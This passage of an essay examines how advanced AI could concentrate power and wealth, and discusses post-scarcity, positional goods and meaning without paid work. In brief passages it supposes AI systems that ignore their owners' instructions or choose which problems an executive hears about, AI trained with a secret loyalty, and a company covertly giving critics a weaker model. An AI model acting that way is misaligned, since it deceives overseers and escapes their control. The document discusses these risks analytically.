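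Control can also become much more concentrated than wealth. In Carvalho's example, an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor then controls 111 companies with a combined value of $300 billion, but has a claim to only about $90 billion of it: $51 billion in the first company, $26 billion in the next ten and $13 billion in the last hundred. The other shareholders have a claim to more than twice as much, but can't outvote the investor at any of the companies, so they might stay rich but have no say in what the companies do.

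Whether today's elites would keep their place depends heavily on how expensive advanced AI is. In Carvalho's view, expensive AI would favour a new elite, but if anyone could build and run AGI cheaply, its developers would have much less power. He expects that the winners would then be people who already had capital and connections and could use cheap AI to build dominant businesses. Carvalho was writing in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model at low cost, and he thought this made it more likely that the leading companies would lose their advantage.

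It is doubtful that cheap AI would protect established wealth. Carvalho compares it to the internet boom of the late 1990s, when investors expected equipment suppliers such as Cisco to make enormous profits. Google, Facebook and Amazon did far better by building services on top of that equipment, but all three were newcomers, so their success hardly suggests that established wealth would be safe.

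### If the owners don't control the machines

All of these outcomes depend on AI systems doing what some person wants. In his interview with Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, imagines a future with one to five leading companies. Each runs a million copies of up to three of its smartest AI systems, so the values of about ten minds determine almost everything. Kokotajlo says nobody currently gets to decide those values, because researchers haven't solved the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.

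If nobody solved the problem of controlling advanced AI, neither wealth nor office would be much protection. A shareholder could own all of a company whose machines ignored its instructions. A dictator guarded by such machines would be under their control. A partial loss of control would be harder to notice. AI systems might follow an executive's orders but also choose which problems the executive heard about. Elites would then have the same reason as everyone else to slow AI development, as they do in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

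But if researchers did learn to make AI obedient, the powerful would have more to fear from one another. Obedience would protect them from the AI itself, but it would also let rivals use AI against them. A general has little reason to fear a rival's robot army unless the robots obey the rival. Some safeguards help with both dangers. Independent auditors examining an AI system's goals, for example, might find goals nobody intended or a loyalty that someone secretly trained into it.

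### Why threatened elites might fail to stop it

Most powerful people would lose from an extreme concentration of power. They also have money, lawyers and influence over legislation, and the political replacement effect suggests that they would block a technology that threatened their position. Hadshar acknowledges that this is the strongest objection to her view, according to Qureshi, who interviewed her. She replies that elites often fail to look after their own interests. Human extinction, for example, would be as bad for the rich as for anyone else, but they disagree about how seriously to take the risk, and many ignore it.

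Rivalry makes it harder for elites to cooperate. Suppose five developers can each choose whether to race to build the most powerful AI, and are equally likely to win if they all race. Each values winning at 300, losing at 0, and a world in which power stays spread out at 100. If all five race, each can expect a value of 60, so they would all be better off if none of them raced. But a developer that races alone wins and gets 300, so each has a reason to race even if the others hold back.

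| One developer's choice | Value if the other four hold back | Value if the other four race |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 100 | 0 |
| Race | 300 | 60 |

If all five developers race, each has a one-in-five chance of winning 300, for an expected value of 60. They would each be better off if they all held back. But each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, so they need an enforceable agreement to hold back.

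Uncertainty about who will win should make such an agreement easier, because anyone who might lose has a reason to accept limits. It helps much less if the developers are overconfident. If each thought it had a 40% chance of winning, racing would seem worth 120 and none of them would want the agreement, even though they couldn't all be right, since their chances would add up to 200%. Hadshar sees similar behaviour in the real world, where AI companies try to reach AGI first and the United States pursues dominance in AI, although none of them can know they will win.

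Gradual change would make it hard to know when to object. A bank's directors would fight a law that handed banking to AI companies. But they might ignore an exemption for data centres one year and a government loan the next, and by the time of an important merger they could be too weak to stop it. Hadshar doubts that even well-connected people could easily distinguish ordinary lobbying and corruption from a permanent loss of power. She expects that, by default, outsiders would know little about who has the best models or the most computing power, or what deals powerful people are making in private. They would also have other worries, such as unemployment or the threat of war. Very fast change would be dangerous too, because courts and legislatures might not have time to respond.

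Some members of the elite might understand that they were losing their place and accept it. Suppose the world's wealth is 100 and one person owns 1. If the world's wealth grew to 10,000 and this person's fortune grew to 20, they would be 20 times richer, but their share would have fallen from 1% to 0.2%. Hadshar worries that people will take that kind of bargain, even if it leaves their children with no political rights and unable to do anything about it.

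People who did object might depend on the companies they were trying to restrain. An army that wanted to test the most advanced AI system might have to rely on the company that built it, because only that company's systems would be good enough to run the test. Carvalho adds that a company could secretly give its critics a worse version of its AI, and they would have trouble proving it. Once governments relied on AI companies for revenue, the companies could demand influence over public spending in return.

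### Why they might succeed

Hadshar agrees that people would resist fiercely if they could see the danger clearly and had nothing more urgent to worry about. They would probably see it more clearly if several developers were competing. A rival company would have the expertise to notice what the leader was doing and a good reason to make it public. Customers could also change supplier if one company raised its prices or gave them biased advice. The insurer in the earlier example would keep most of its savings if three companies sold equally good AI.

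Whether several developers could keep pace with each other depends partly on how fast AI improves once it does most AI research. If each improvement made the next one much easier, a company a few months ahead might greatly extend its lead, but if improvements became harder to find, the others could catch up. Slower progress would also give institutions more time, though Hadshar doesn't think it would remove the danger. She expects the world to change much faster than it does today even without a sudden leap in AI.

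Competition between developers would not by itself prevent one person or a small group from holding power. A head of state could buy personally loyal AI systems from several companies unless every company refused. The heads of equally matched companies could also make the important decisions together, which would leave a small committee in charge instead of one person.

Foreign governments might be a stronger check. A country without advanced AI of its own could lose much of its tax revenue and come to rely on the United States for its defence, so its rulers have good reason to act early. Carvalho recommends that other democracies develop their own systems, and mentions projects in Denmark, India and Japan. All three projects rely on the American company Nvidia, mostly for chips, so they would make those countries more independent, but not completely.

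Elites who wanted to resist might also find allies among manual workers. If AI could do office work long before robots could do most physical jobs, electricians and builders could become more valuable for some years. Hadshar hopes people would use this time to strengthen their institutions while their work still gave them leverage. Legislatures, courts and journalists could get access to AI as good as the government's, and the law could require military systems to refuse illegal orders.

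Many of these measures would help one part of the elite against another, which makes it hard for elites to agree on the details. Closer government supervision of AI companies, for example, would make it harder for an executive to seize power but could make it easier for an official. Carvalho thinks ordinary citizens may have to rely on this rivalry, or on a sympathetic part of the elite, to protect their freedom. He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot. He accepts that they would have less expertise, but they would be more likely to share the public's interests than those of people connected to the AI companies.

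Carvalho wants governments to act before anyone knows who will gain from AI. While several companies and countries still think they could lose, they have a reason to accept limits on the winner. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to agree, and the others have less to offer in return.

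## Post-scarcity: what abundance would and would not settle

Who ended up with the machines would matter much less if there were plenty for everyone. Many people who expect AI to do most work also expect post-scarcity, a condition in which everyone can have most goods with little or no human labour. Some writers use the word to mean only that everyone has enough food, housing and medical care, while others mean something much stronger, an end to all conflict over resources.

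A country could feed and house everyone while most other goods stayed expensive, and goods can become nearly free without ending conflict. Recorded music is already nearly free, since people can listen to almost any song they have heard of for a small monthly fee. But a singer's concert still has only 30 seats in the front row, and people compete for them however cheap recordings are. That conflict would end only if people stopped caring where they sat.

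People who predict post-scarcity often have good reasons to think everyone could have enough. But they also conclude, for instance, that money won't matter or that nobody will mind how much the rich own, which would require conflict to disappear too.

### Keynes's forecast

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that the Great Depression, then just beginning, was obscuring a long-term rise in living standards. He estimated that living standards in the leading parts of the world had never varied by more than a factor of two in the 4,000 years before 1700. Since then, inventions and the accumulation of capital had raised them about fourfold in Europe and the United States. He expected people in the most advanced countries to be four to eight times better off within a hundred years, provided there were no major wars or large increases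 in population.

Keynes then divided human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because satisfying them "lifts us above" other people. He accepted that relative needs might be insatiable, since the standard rises as everyone gets richer. But he thought people would soon satisfy their absolute needs well enough to prefer putting their energy into things other than getting richer. They would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, partly because most of them would be unhappy with nothing to do.

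Keynes's forecast about income came true early. Income per person in Britain and the United States is already more than four times its 1930 level, even though the Second World War followed and the world's population has roughly quadrupled. He was also right that farming would soon need far fewer people.

The fifteen-hour week that Keynes predicted did not arrive. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and most productivity gains since then went to people who were already well off. That helps explain why ordinary workers didn't take more time off, but many well-paid people could afford to work fifteen hours a week and choose not to. Some enjoy their work. Others want things that didn't exist in Keynes's time, or want to keep up with colleagues who also work long hours.

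Keynes expected some people to go on chasing wealth after everyone had enough. He compared such a person to someone who loves only his cat's kittens, then only their kittens, and so never enjoys a cat. He thought society would stop admiring these people once it no longer needed them to accumulate capital. He didn't discuss what they might do with their wealth, or whether anyone could stop them.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

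The economist Fred Hirsch developed the idea of relative needs in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. He used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on others having less of them, such as high rank, political influence or the best site for a house. Economic growth can't give everyone these goods, even if it can give everyone a car.

Suppose a town has 1,000 households and 50 rental houses overlooking a bay. Every household wants one of these houses and will spend up to a quarter of its income on rent. The 51st richest household earns £88,000 a year, so it would pay up to £22,000. The rent settles just above that, and the 50 richest households get the houses. Now everyone's income doubles. The 51st household can offer £44,000, so the rent rises to just above £44,000. The same 50 households live by the bay, and their landlords collect twice as much. A family whose income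 has gone from £30,000 to £60,000 can buy much more food, clothing and furniture if factories can supply them, but it still cannot afford a house by the bay.

If machines made food, clothing and furniture almost free instead, the result would be similar. Households would have more money to bid for the houses, so rents would rise. Today, the 51st household can overtake the 50th by working more or getting a promotion. But if nobody earned wages and the state paid everyone the same income, the order would depend on what people already owned.

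A town could respond by turning the shore into a public park or holding a lottery for the houses, and its people could compete over other things. But somebody has to choose the park or the lottery, and the 50 households by the bay would probably object.

### What Imas and Trammell expect to stay scarce

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also directs work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, has measured how much people value having what others can't. His *What will be scarce?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some other participants, chosen at random, would not be allowed to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. In another experiment, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person but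 only 21% to one made with AI, apparently because people assumed that AI could always make another.

Imas expects people, like the household that spent its savings on care, teaching and live music, to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, which is goods and services they value partly because a human provides them. Cheap food once shifted spending and jobs in a similar way. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. Imas accepts that land, energy and computing power may also stay scarce and absorb a good deal of income.

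Trammell, who co-wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century*, works through a simple version of this argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). A person's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods (K) and human services (L):

Satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In a simple model, machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only up to 1. The number of people is fixed, so the supply of human services stays at 1 unit while the supply of machine-made goods grows. Each additional unit of machine-made goods adds less satisfaction than the last, so their price falls. People spend about 9% of their money on human services when there is 1 unit of machine-made goods, 52% when there are 5, and 99% when there are 10. Even a mild taste for human services could therefore direct most income to workers once machine-made goods are abundant.

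Trammell doubts that people with enough goods will spend the rest of their income on human services, because inventors keep finding new things for machines to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people with enough horses, cheese and yurts would spend everything else on singers, but their descendants bought cars and phones. Human services also take time to consume. Even a free concert takes up an evening, and if machines offered a much more enjoyable one, many people might not go.

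In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Imas said that nobody has the data to settle the question, which would require measuring how much more people would pay to keep a human in each kind of job. Trammell's objection is persuasive about the long run, since we can't predict from what billionaires buy today how people will spend money on things that don't exist yet. Imas makes a narrower claim about what rich countries will buy as AI makes today's goods cheap, and he could be right even if labour's share eventually falls close to zero.

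They disagree about wages, but neither expects scarcity to end. Trammell lists things that would stay scarce, including natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, patented products and inventions too new for mass production. He also describes "contest goods", which people want because they need more than a rival has. Armies, computer security, lawyers and political campaigning are all partly contest goods. If both sides in a lawsuit hire ten times as many AI lawyers, neither is obviously nearer to winning.

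Abundance would affect lawsuits and wars differently. Once both sides in a lawsuit have enough lawyers, the evidence may decide the case, and adding more lawyers would not help. In a war, Trammell suggests, having the larger force could matter more as both sides grow. Luck sometimes lets the weaker side win when forces are small, but it might even out when they are enormous, so that the larger side almost always won. Each side would then have a reason to keep building up its forces, however large they already were.

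### Frase's four futures

Abundance can coexist with hierarchy in peacetime too. The sociologist Peter Frase set out the possibilities in *Four Futures*, a 2011 essay he later expanded into a book. He assumed that machines could do nearly all the work. He then asked whether society would treat people as equals and whether resources would be abundant, which depends largely on clean energy and raw materials.

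| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Communism: people have what they need and work only because they want to | Rentism: owners charge everyone else for the use of designs and machines |
| Scarcity | Socialism: people share limited resources and the burden of living within them | Exterminism: the rich keep what there is and abandon or kill people they no longer need |

Rentism is the hardest of the four to reconcile with the usual idea of post-scarcity. Frase had worked it out a year earlier in *Anti-Star Trek* (2010), using *Star Trek*'s replicator, a machine that can copy any object without human labour. In the television series, replicators and nearly free energy have made money unnecessary. In Frase's version, a company licenses the replicators and forbids customers to copy them, and other companies own the designs. Captain Picard would pay a fee each time he ordered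 Earl Grey tea, even though the tea cost nothing to make. The scarcity would come from laws, which guards would enforce.

AI companies already do something like this. Copying a finished model costs very little, but they keep many of their best models on their own servers and charge for access. People might get round such restrictions, as they did when they shared music files. It would be harder to get round someone who owned the power stations and factories, so owning the machines is probably a firmer basis for rentism than owning the designs.

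Frase thought rentism would be unstable because people without jobs make poor customers, a point *The Triple Revolution* had made in 1964. The owners as a group would gain from giving their customers an income, but each would prefer the others to pay for it. This problem looks less serious now than when Frase described it. Owners could sell to one another, as Drago and Laine expect, and Imas argued in the interview with Patel that a lack of demand would shrink the economy only if the rich stopped both wanting to buy more and investing. Both are unlikely when new machines are profitable. If the owners don't need ordinary customers, rentism could last much longer, and the owners would have one less reason to share.

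The economist Robin Hanson objected to the comparison in *Why Hate Anti-Star Trek?* on Overcoming Bias, arguing that Star Trek's society is very hierarchical because its heroes serve in a military fleet whose large budget must come at somebody's expense. Frase (2011) replied in *Anti-Star Trek Revisited* that he had only wanted to isolate the effect of post-scarcity technology. Hanson's example still supports Frase's general case, because replicators don't determine who commands the fleet.

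Frase's communism wouldn't abolish rank either. People would still compete for respect, and popular people would find it easier to become more popular. He hoped for many separate hierarchies, so that a famous musician couldn't turn fame into political authority. Money now connects these hierarchies, because a rich person can buy a newspaper, a football club and a politician's attention. Separating them would require political limits on what wealth can buy, which cheap goods wouldn't bring about.

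### Why sharing looks cheap

The leaders of AI companies mostly promise that goods and expertise will become cheap. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, sums up their hopes in two phrases, Anthropic's "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and OpenAI's "intelligence too cheap to meter". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2021 that people can afford a good life if they get more money or if prices fall, and that technology would rapidly lower many prices. Elon Musk has promised a "universal high income", with no shortage of goods or services. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, however, wrote in the 2024 essay that introduced the datacentre phrase that he was less confident about AI reducing inequality than about AI producing inventions.

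PC Gamer's *In a mere decade 'everyone on Earth will be capable of accomplishing* reports Altman's prediction that within ten years everyone could accomplish more than the most impactful person can today. That might be possible for work such as designing a drug or writing a large program, but not for influence over other people, because not everyone can have an unusual amount of influence at once.

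The optimistic case usually takes roughly this form:

1. AI will make output grow enormously.
2. A tiny share of that output would be enough to make everyone rich.
3. Giving up a tiny share would cost the owners of AI almost nothing.
4. They will therefore share it.

The first premise is less clear than it looks, because a hundred times as many robots would not mean a hundred times as much of everything. Trammell (2026) points out in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technology could in principle advance many times faster without much change in the growth of real GDP, the standard measure of output.

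If output grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces now. Divided equally, that would give each person today's average world income, roughly $14,000 a year. If output grew a thousandfold, 1% would give everyone about $140,000. This supports the second premise for anything machines can make, but not for the houses by the bay, whose price would depend on what the owners of the other 99% were willing to pay.

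The third premise is plausible for owners who want only a comfortable life. Someone whose income rises from 1 to 1,000 would hardly notice losing 10. When giving costs them so little, even a weak motive can be enough. The owners might feel some sympathy, want admiration or prefer to avoid trouble. In an economy a thousand times larger, even if only one owner in a hundred gave away a tenth of their income, the gifts would equal today's entire world output. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers such a future, in which a small public income and some private charity "let even the poor live like kings".

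But people often fail to do things that would cost them little. On paper, lifting everyone above the extreme poverty line would take much less than 1% of the world's income, yet the rich have not paid it. Wars and bad governments make the task harder in practice, but they don't explain all of the shortfall. The fourth step therefore requires a reason to share as well as a low cost of sharing.

### What owners might want more

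Some owners may care more about their position than their comfort. Nobody can spend a billion dollars on themselves, as Frase observed in *Four Futures*, yet some hedge fund managers earn that much in a year and keep working for more. For them, money is a measure of status and a source of power over others. An owner closely matched with a rival might not want to give away 1% of their wealth if the rival gives nothing. A tax that took 1% from both would leave their ranking unchanged, so these owners should object less to a tax than to a voluntary gift, if they trust the government to collect it from everyone.

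Owners who want power over the public could give people a generous income and still keep control of the machines, as the city did when it paid its tram drivers to stay at home. Competition for power is therefore a stronger reason to expect owners to resist universal basic capital, or any other scheme that gives citizens control, than to expect them to let people starve.

Rivalry between states makes the cost of sharing more serious, because no single government can tax them all. Two states might start with equal machine economies, each of which doubles every year if the state reinvests everything. If one gives its people 1% of output every year while its rival reinvests everything, its economy will be 5% smaller than the rival's after 10 years and 22% smaller after 50. Trammell suggests that large wars might nearly always go to the larger side. If so, the generals of the state that shares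 would object to the payments.

The state could avoid most of this by paying people a fixed amount, so that their share of output shrank as the economy grew. If the payment equalled 1% of output in the first year and never rose, the economy would never fall more than 1% behind. People could live very comfortably on it if the first year's output was already enormous. But after ten years they would receive about 0.001% of what the machines produced, and would have a correspondingly small claim on land, influence and anything else in limited supply.

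Most rich democracies have foreign rivals, yet they spend several times as much on pensions as on their armed forces. Governments today do not act as if every small advantage over a rival mattered. They might become less generous if machines did the fighting and growth were fast enough for a small lead to become decisive.

Owners could also have uses for wealth that never run out. Trammell's example in Forethought's essay is a philanthropist who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible and can use capital to create happy artificial minds. Suppose each unit of capital spent this way gives her 0.1 units of satisfaction, and her own enjoyment of machine-made goods follows the earlier formula. She spends about 4.6 units on herself, beyond which she gets more satisfaction from creating minds. If she owns a million units, a 1% levy reduces her satisfaction by 1,000 units, a hundred times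 the most she could ever get from machine-made goods for herself. An owner who wanted only those goods would lose almost nothing. The philanthropist may also care about poor people, but she would weigh helping them against creating new minds with the same money.

Few owners are likely to think like this philanthropist, but other ambitions could have the same effect. Examples from the interview with Patel included living forever, spreading a religion or a political belief, and colonising other solar systems. Patel noted that Musk, the richest person in the world, already talks about launching material from the Moon. Imas replied that most people who make great fortunes want admiration, and that many past industrialists ended up building libraries. Trammell answered that some rich people have always wanted to accumulate without limit, but they never took over the economy because they died and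 left their money to heirs or foundations that spent it. If a few such people lived long enough, they could come to own nearly everything, just as the saver outgrew the spender.

Even ambitions on that scale leave plenty of room. Astral Codex Ten notes that the galaxy has about 400 billion stars and the world has about 3,000 billionaires, or more than 130 million stars per billionaire. Billionaires who wanted to settle those stars would need people to live there, and might compete for colonists by offering good conditions. But they might instead fill the new worlds with their own descendants or with people designed to order, and then they would have no reason to offer anyone on Earth anything.

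## Self-actualisation: the promise of a life without paid work

Suppose the owners of the machines did share, and everyone had a comfortable income without working. Many people who hope for this expect self-actualisation, or developing one's own capacities and purposes, to replace paid work. Keynes hoped for something similar when he predicted a fifteen-hour week. The idea is older than Keynes, and its early supporters made it conditional on who would own the machines.

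### Marx and Wilde on free time

In *Capital*, Karl Marx argued that every society must do some work to survive. He thought people could be free in that work only if they ran it together and did it with as little effort as possible. The "true realm of freedom" lay beyond this work, in activity that people pursue for its own sake, and reaching it required a shorter working day.

In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx explained why machines would not shorten the working day by themselves. Suppose a worker produces enough to live on in six hours and works another six for the employer. A new machine cuts the first six hours to three. The working day could fall from twelve hours to nine, and the employer would still get six. But the employer keeps the day at twelve hours and now gets nine. Marx concluded that machines would free everyone's time only once workers controlled what they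 produced beyond their own needs. He also thought that free time changes who people are. If so, how tired workers spend their Sundays is a poor guide to how they would spend a life of leisure.

In *The Soul of Man under Socialism* (1891), Oscar Wilde wanted machines to do all the dull and unpleasant work, from mining coal to running messages on wet days. People would spend their time making or reading beautiful things, or simply admiring the world. But if one man owns a machine that does the work of five hundred, Wilde wrote, the five hundred go hungry while he has far more than he needs. Wilde therefore wanted the machines to belong to everyone. But he also thought that a socialist government with power over people's work would leave them worse off than before.

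Wilde cited Byron, Shelley, Browning and a few other writers with private incomes as evidence that leisure brings out the best in people. This is weak evidence, since many rich heirs wrote nothing of note, and Keats, whom Wilde also admired, was often short of money.

### Maslow's order of needs

The psychologist Abraham Maslow's *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943) made "self-actualization" a familiar term. Maslow took the word from the neurologist Kurt Goldstein and used it for the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming. Depending on the person, that might mean painting, inventing, or being a good parent or athlete.

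Maslow thought that this desire usually comes last. A person who lacks everything wants food most. Once people have enough to eat, they want safety, then love and a place in a group, then esteem, which includes their own achievements and other people's respect. They become restless for something more only when they have most of this. As an illustration, he guessed that the average American had satisfied 85% of their physical needs but only 10% of their need for self-actualisation.

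Maslow's theory appeals to people who expect abundance because, if machines provide food and safety, everyone can move on to higher needs. But love and esteem come before self-actualisation in his order, and machines can't provide other people's respect. Many people now get much of that respect from their jobs.

Maslow recognised exceptions to this order. Some people create things even when they are hungry or lonely. Others, including people who have been unemployed for a long time, may lower their hopes permanently and be satisfied for life with enough to eat. He also thought that people needed certain freedoms, such as freedom to speak and to seek information, before they could satisfy any of these needs securely.

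Later research supports Maslow's list of needs better than his ordering of them. In 1976 Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell reviewed studies that had asked people to rank their needs, and none had produced the order Maslow predicted, according to Replication Index's *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs* (2023). Louis Tay and Ed Diener later compared survey answers collected in 123 countries between 2005 and 2010. The University of Illinois' *Researchers look for ingredients of happiness around the world* reports that people who had met more of the needs were happier everywhere, but the order made little difference. People who had enough money, food and shelter tended to rate their lives higher overall, while those who had respect, friendship and a sense of mastery tended to enjoy daily life more, even if they still lacked basic things.

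These are correlations, and happier people may find it easier to make friends or learn new skills. Still, the correlations are a reason to doubt that people are waiting for abundance before they develop their abilities, or that abundance alone would make them start.

### The argument and three objections

The promise of a life without paid work usually rests on an argument like this:

1. For most people, paid work is mainly a means of getting an income.
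2. It takes up time and energy that they would rather spend on things they value for their own sake.
3. Automation could give them the income without the work.
4. Automation would therefore free them to pursue what they value.

One objection is that people need work for the structure and standing it gives them, so the argument's first step is wrong. Another is that a fulfilling life needs resources, and whoever controls the machines could withhold them. People may also want influence over their society, which they could lack even with plenty of leisure.

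### The unemployed of Marienthal

The most famous evidence that people need work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed during the Depression. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel described what happened to the villagers in *Marienthal*, first published in German in 1933. Their fieldwork began in late 1931, more than two years after the factory had begun to shut down. By then, only about one family in five had a member with a regular job. The researchers ran sewing classes and handed out clothes to get to know people without seeming to study them. According to Migrant Knowledge (2020), a history blog, they compiled records on 478 families and got 80 people to write down how they spent a day.

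Many of the men could barely account for their time. One woke his sons, fetched wood and water, and went out to avoid his wife's question about what she should cook. His next entry was "In the meantime midday comes around." Later he put down an hour for a walk home of about 300 yards. The researchers also hid behind a window and counted how often people stopped on the main street. Of 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, compared with 5 of 32 women. The women had also lost their wages, but they still had households to run.

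Unemployed people in Marienthal had more free time, but they read less and took less part in politics. Lazarsfeld (1932) reported in *An unemployed village* that loans from the free library fell by half. Many people stopped reading newspapers even when they were free, and left political organisations that no longer charged them a subscription. Marienthal had been a stronghold of the labour movement, and many socialists at the time expected mass unemployment to make workers rebel.

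The effects of idleness are hard to separate from those of poverty. The villagers lived on about one schilling a day each, and half of their suppers were just coffee and a little bread. Lazarsfeld classed 14% of them as unbroken, 47% as resigned and 39% as broken. The unbroken had an average monthly income of 34 schillings, the resigned 30 and the broken 23. Unemployment relief fell the longer people were out of work, so the poorest had often been idle longest. About 60 people had already moved away, probably including some of the most energetic.

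A recent experiment in the same place partly avoids the problem of extreme poverty. In 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria began offering a guaranteed job to anyone in the municipality that includes Marienthal who had been unemployed for more than nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, paired similar people and chose at random which of each pair would start first. They also compared the town with similar ones. Almost everyone accepted the offer. Their *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), published by Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, reports large improvements in how participants structured their time, how often they saw other people and how far they felt recognised, but no change in their physical health.

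This is good evidence that a job helps people who have been out of work for a long time, though participants' incomes also rose by about €150 a month. But an earlier version of the study, Kasy and Lehner (2022), found that future participants' well-being and social standing had improved before their jobs started, so knowing that a job was waiting seems to have helped too.

### Why unemployment is a poor guide

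People who lose their jobs today lose income, and officials may question whether they are trying hard enough to find work. Their friends are busy on weekdays, and strangers at parties ask what they do. If nobody needed a job, there would be no reason to expect people without one to apologise for it, and people would be free to do things together on weekdays, such as rehearse in a choir.

Two studies suggest that being expected to work matters a good deal to how unemployed people feel. The economist Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy when more of the people around them were also unemployed. In 2014 Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had no job before or after. The main change was that nobody expected them to work any more.

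Marienthal doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because most people's neighbours there were also out of work, yet the villagers still became apathetic. But the rest of Austria still treated a job as normal, and the villagers had grown up expecting to have one and were also hungry. Marienthal shows that free time and idle neighbours are not enough for a good life, but not how people would live if they had plenty of money and had prepared since childhood for a life without a job.

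The difference in training was visible even in the village. When the researchers offered a pair of trousers as the prize for an essay on "How I see my future", only fifteen young people entered. The five apprentices among them had detailed plans for their trades. The rest wrote about a better world or the coming of socialism but had no personal plans. A society without jobs might need to replace apprenticeship as much as wages.

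### What people do with extra money

Lottery winners gain money without losing a job. A 1978 American study famously found that 22 winners were no happier than 22 other people, but a real difference could easily go undetected in so small a group. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed far more players, in Sweden, 5 to 22 years after they won or lost. Big winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect had not faded after more than a decade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

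Lottery winners do work less, though researchers disagree about how much. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote (2001) studied players in Massachusetts whose prizes came in yearly instalments, and found that each extra dollar a year reduced earnings by about 11 cents. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues, using American tax records, put the figure at about 50 cents. Even at the higher figure, winners as a group gave up much less in wages than they received. They may have kept working because they enjoyed it, or because the prize was too small to retire on. They also still lived among people with jobs, so they could maintain their social standing by staying in work.

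The research group OpenResearch ran a more controlled test in Texas and Illinois. It randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the first results on employment in 2024. Recipients worked about 1.3 or 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, and most of that time went to leisure. The quality of their jobs did not clearly improve, and education did not rise overall, though there were signs that younger recipients studied more.

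This would disappoint anyone who expected recipients to write a lot of poetry, but twelve minutes a day isn't long enough to write much. The recipients also knew that the money would stop, so few could sensibly abandon their careers. It would also be unfair to count leisure as a failure, since a tired parent who spends an extra hour with friends may be doing what they value.

A German trial had more encouraging results. Recipients got €1,200 a month for three years, and Economics for Inclusive Prosperity reports almost no effect on whether they had a job. Their mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose improved considerably, and much of the gain lasted after the payments ended. They slept more, saw more of their friends and gave more away. Several North American trials, including OpenResearch's, found weaker effects on mental health or none. Kasy and Lehner think the German payments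 were large and predictable enough to let people change their lives.

None of these studies examined what happens when everyone loses paid work. Together they suggest that losing a job does far more harm than having the money to refuse one. The first step of the argument is too simple, because people clearly get more than wages from work. But the same evidence gives little reason to think that only an employer could provide those other benefits.

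### Purpose when nothing needs doing

A society without jobs might still leave people with plenty of useful things to do, such as raising children or repairing a neighbour's roof. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if machines did those better too. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people don't need to work for a living, from deep redundancy, in which their unpaid efforts are unnecessary as well. A retired person who runs to stay healthy, for example, would lose that reason for running if a pill gave the same health without effort. A more uncomfortable question is whether parents would still have reason to care for their child themselves if a machine could identify the child's needs better than they could.

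Bostrom thinks much of value would remain without paid work. Pleasure and beauty don't have to be useful. People can also adopt goals that require their own effort, as they do in games. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but would gain nothing by carrying it there. Millions of people still play chess, even though computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s.

Some people would find a life of games hollow because they could drop a goal they had chosen for themselves at any time. Bostrom's more persuasive answer is that other people can give us purposes that machines can't fulfil. If your sister wants you to sing at her wedding, a better singer can't take your place. The same applies to keeping a promise, or to a religious ceremony that people must perform themselves. These purposes are less arbitrary than a game, and they meet part of the need for standing because somebody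 wants that particular person to be there.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom assumes that the world's practical and political problems have been solved so that he can examine what would be left. That is reasonable in a book about meaning, but the book can't reassure anyone who doubts that those problems will be solved.

### A contented island

An island has 10,000 people and one owner, whose machines produce everything. She gives everyone a good house and medical care. When a woman wants to study coral, the owner provides a boat and a laboratory. She has never refused a reasonable request, and nearly all the islanders say they are happy when visitors ask.

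Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defends an old idea of freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody is in a position to interfere with you just because they choose to. By that standard, these people would not be free, even if nobody ever interfered with them. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only with the master's permission. The coral researcher likewise has her boat only with the owner's permission. If she writes a play that makes fun of the owner, she may leave out the best scene for fear of losing the boat.

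Wilde similarly thought that people under kind authority live in "a sort of coarse comfort, like petted animals" and never realise that their opinions are somebody else's. He called kind slave-owners the worst, because they hid the horror of slavery. A slave would still be right to prefer a kind owner, but Wilde's point applies to the islanders' answers to the visitors, since people can come to want only what they expect to get. Lazarsfeld saw this in Marienthal, where many people's wishes had shrunk to fit their circumstances.

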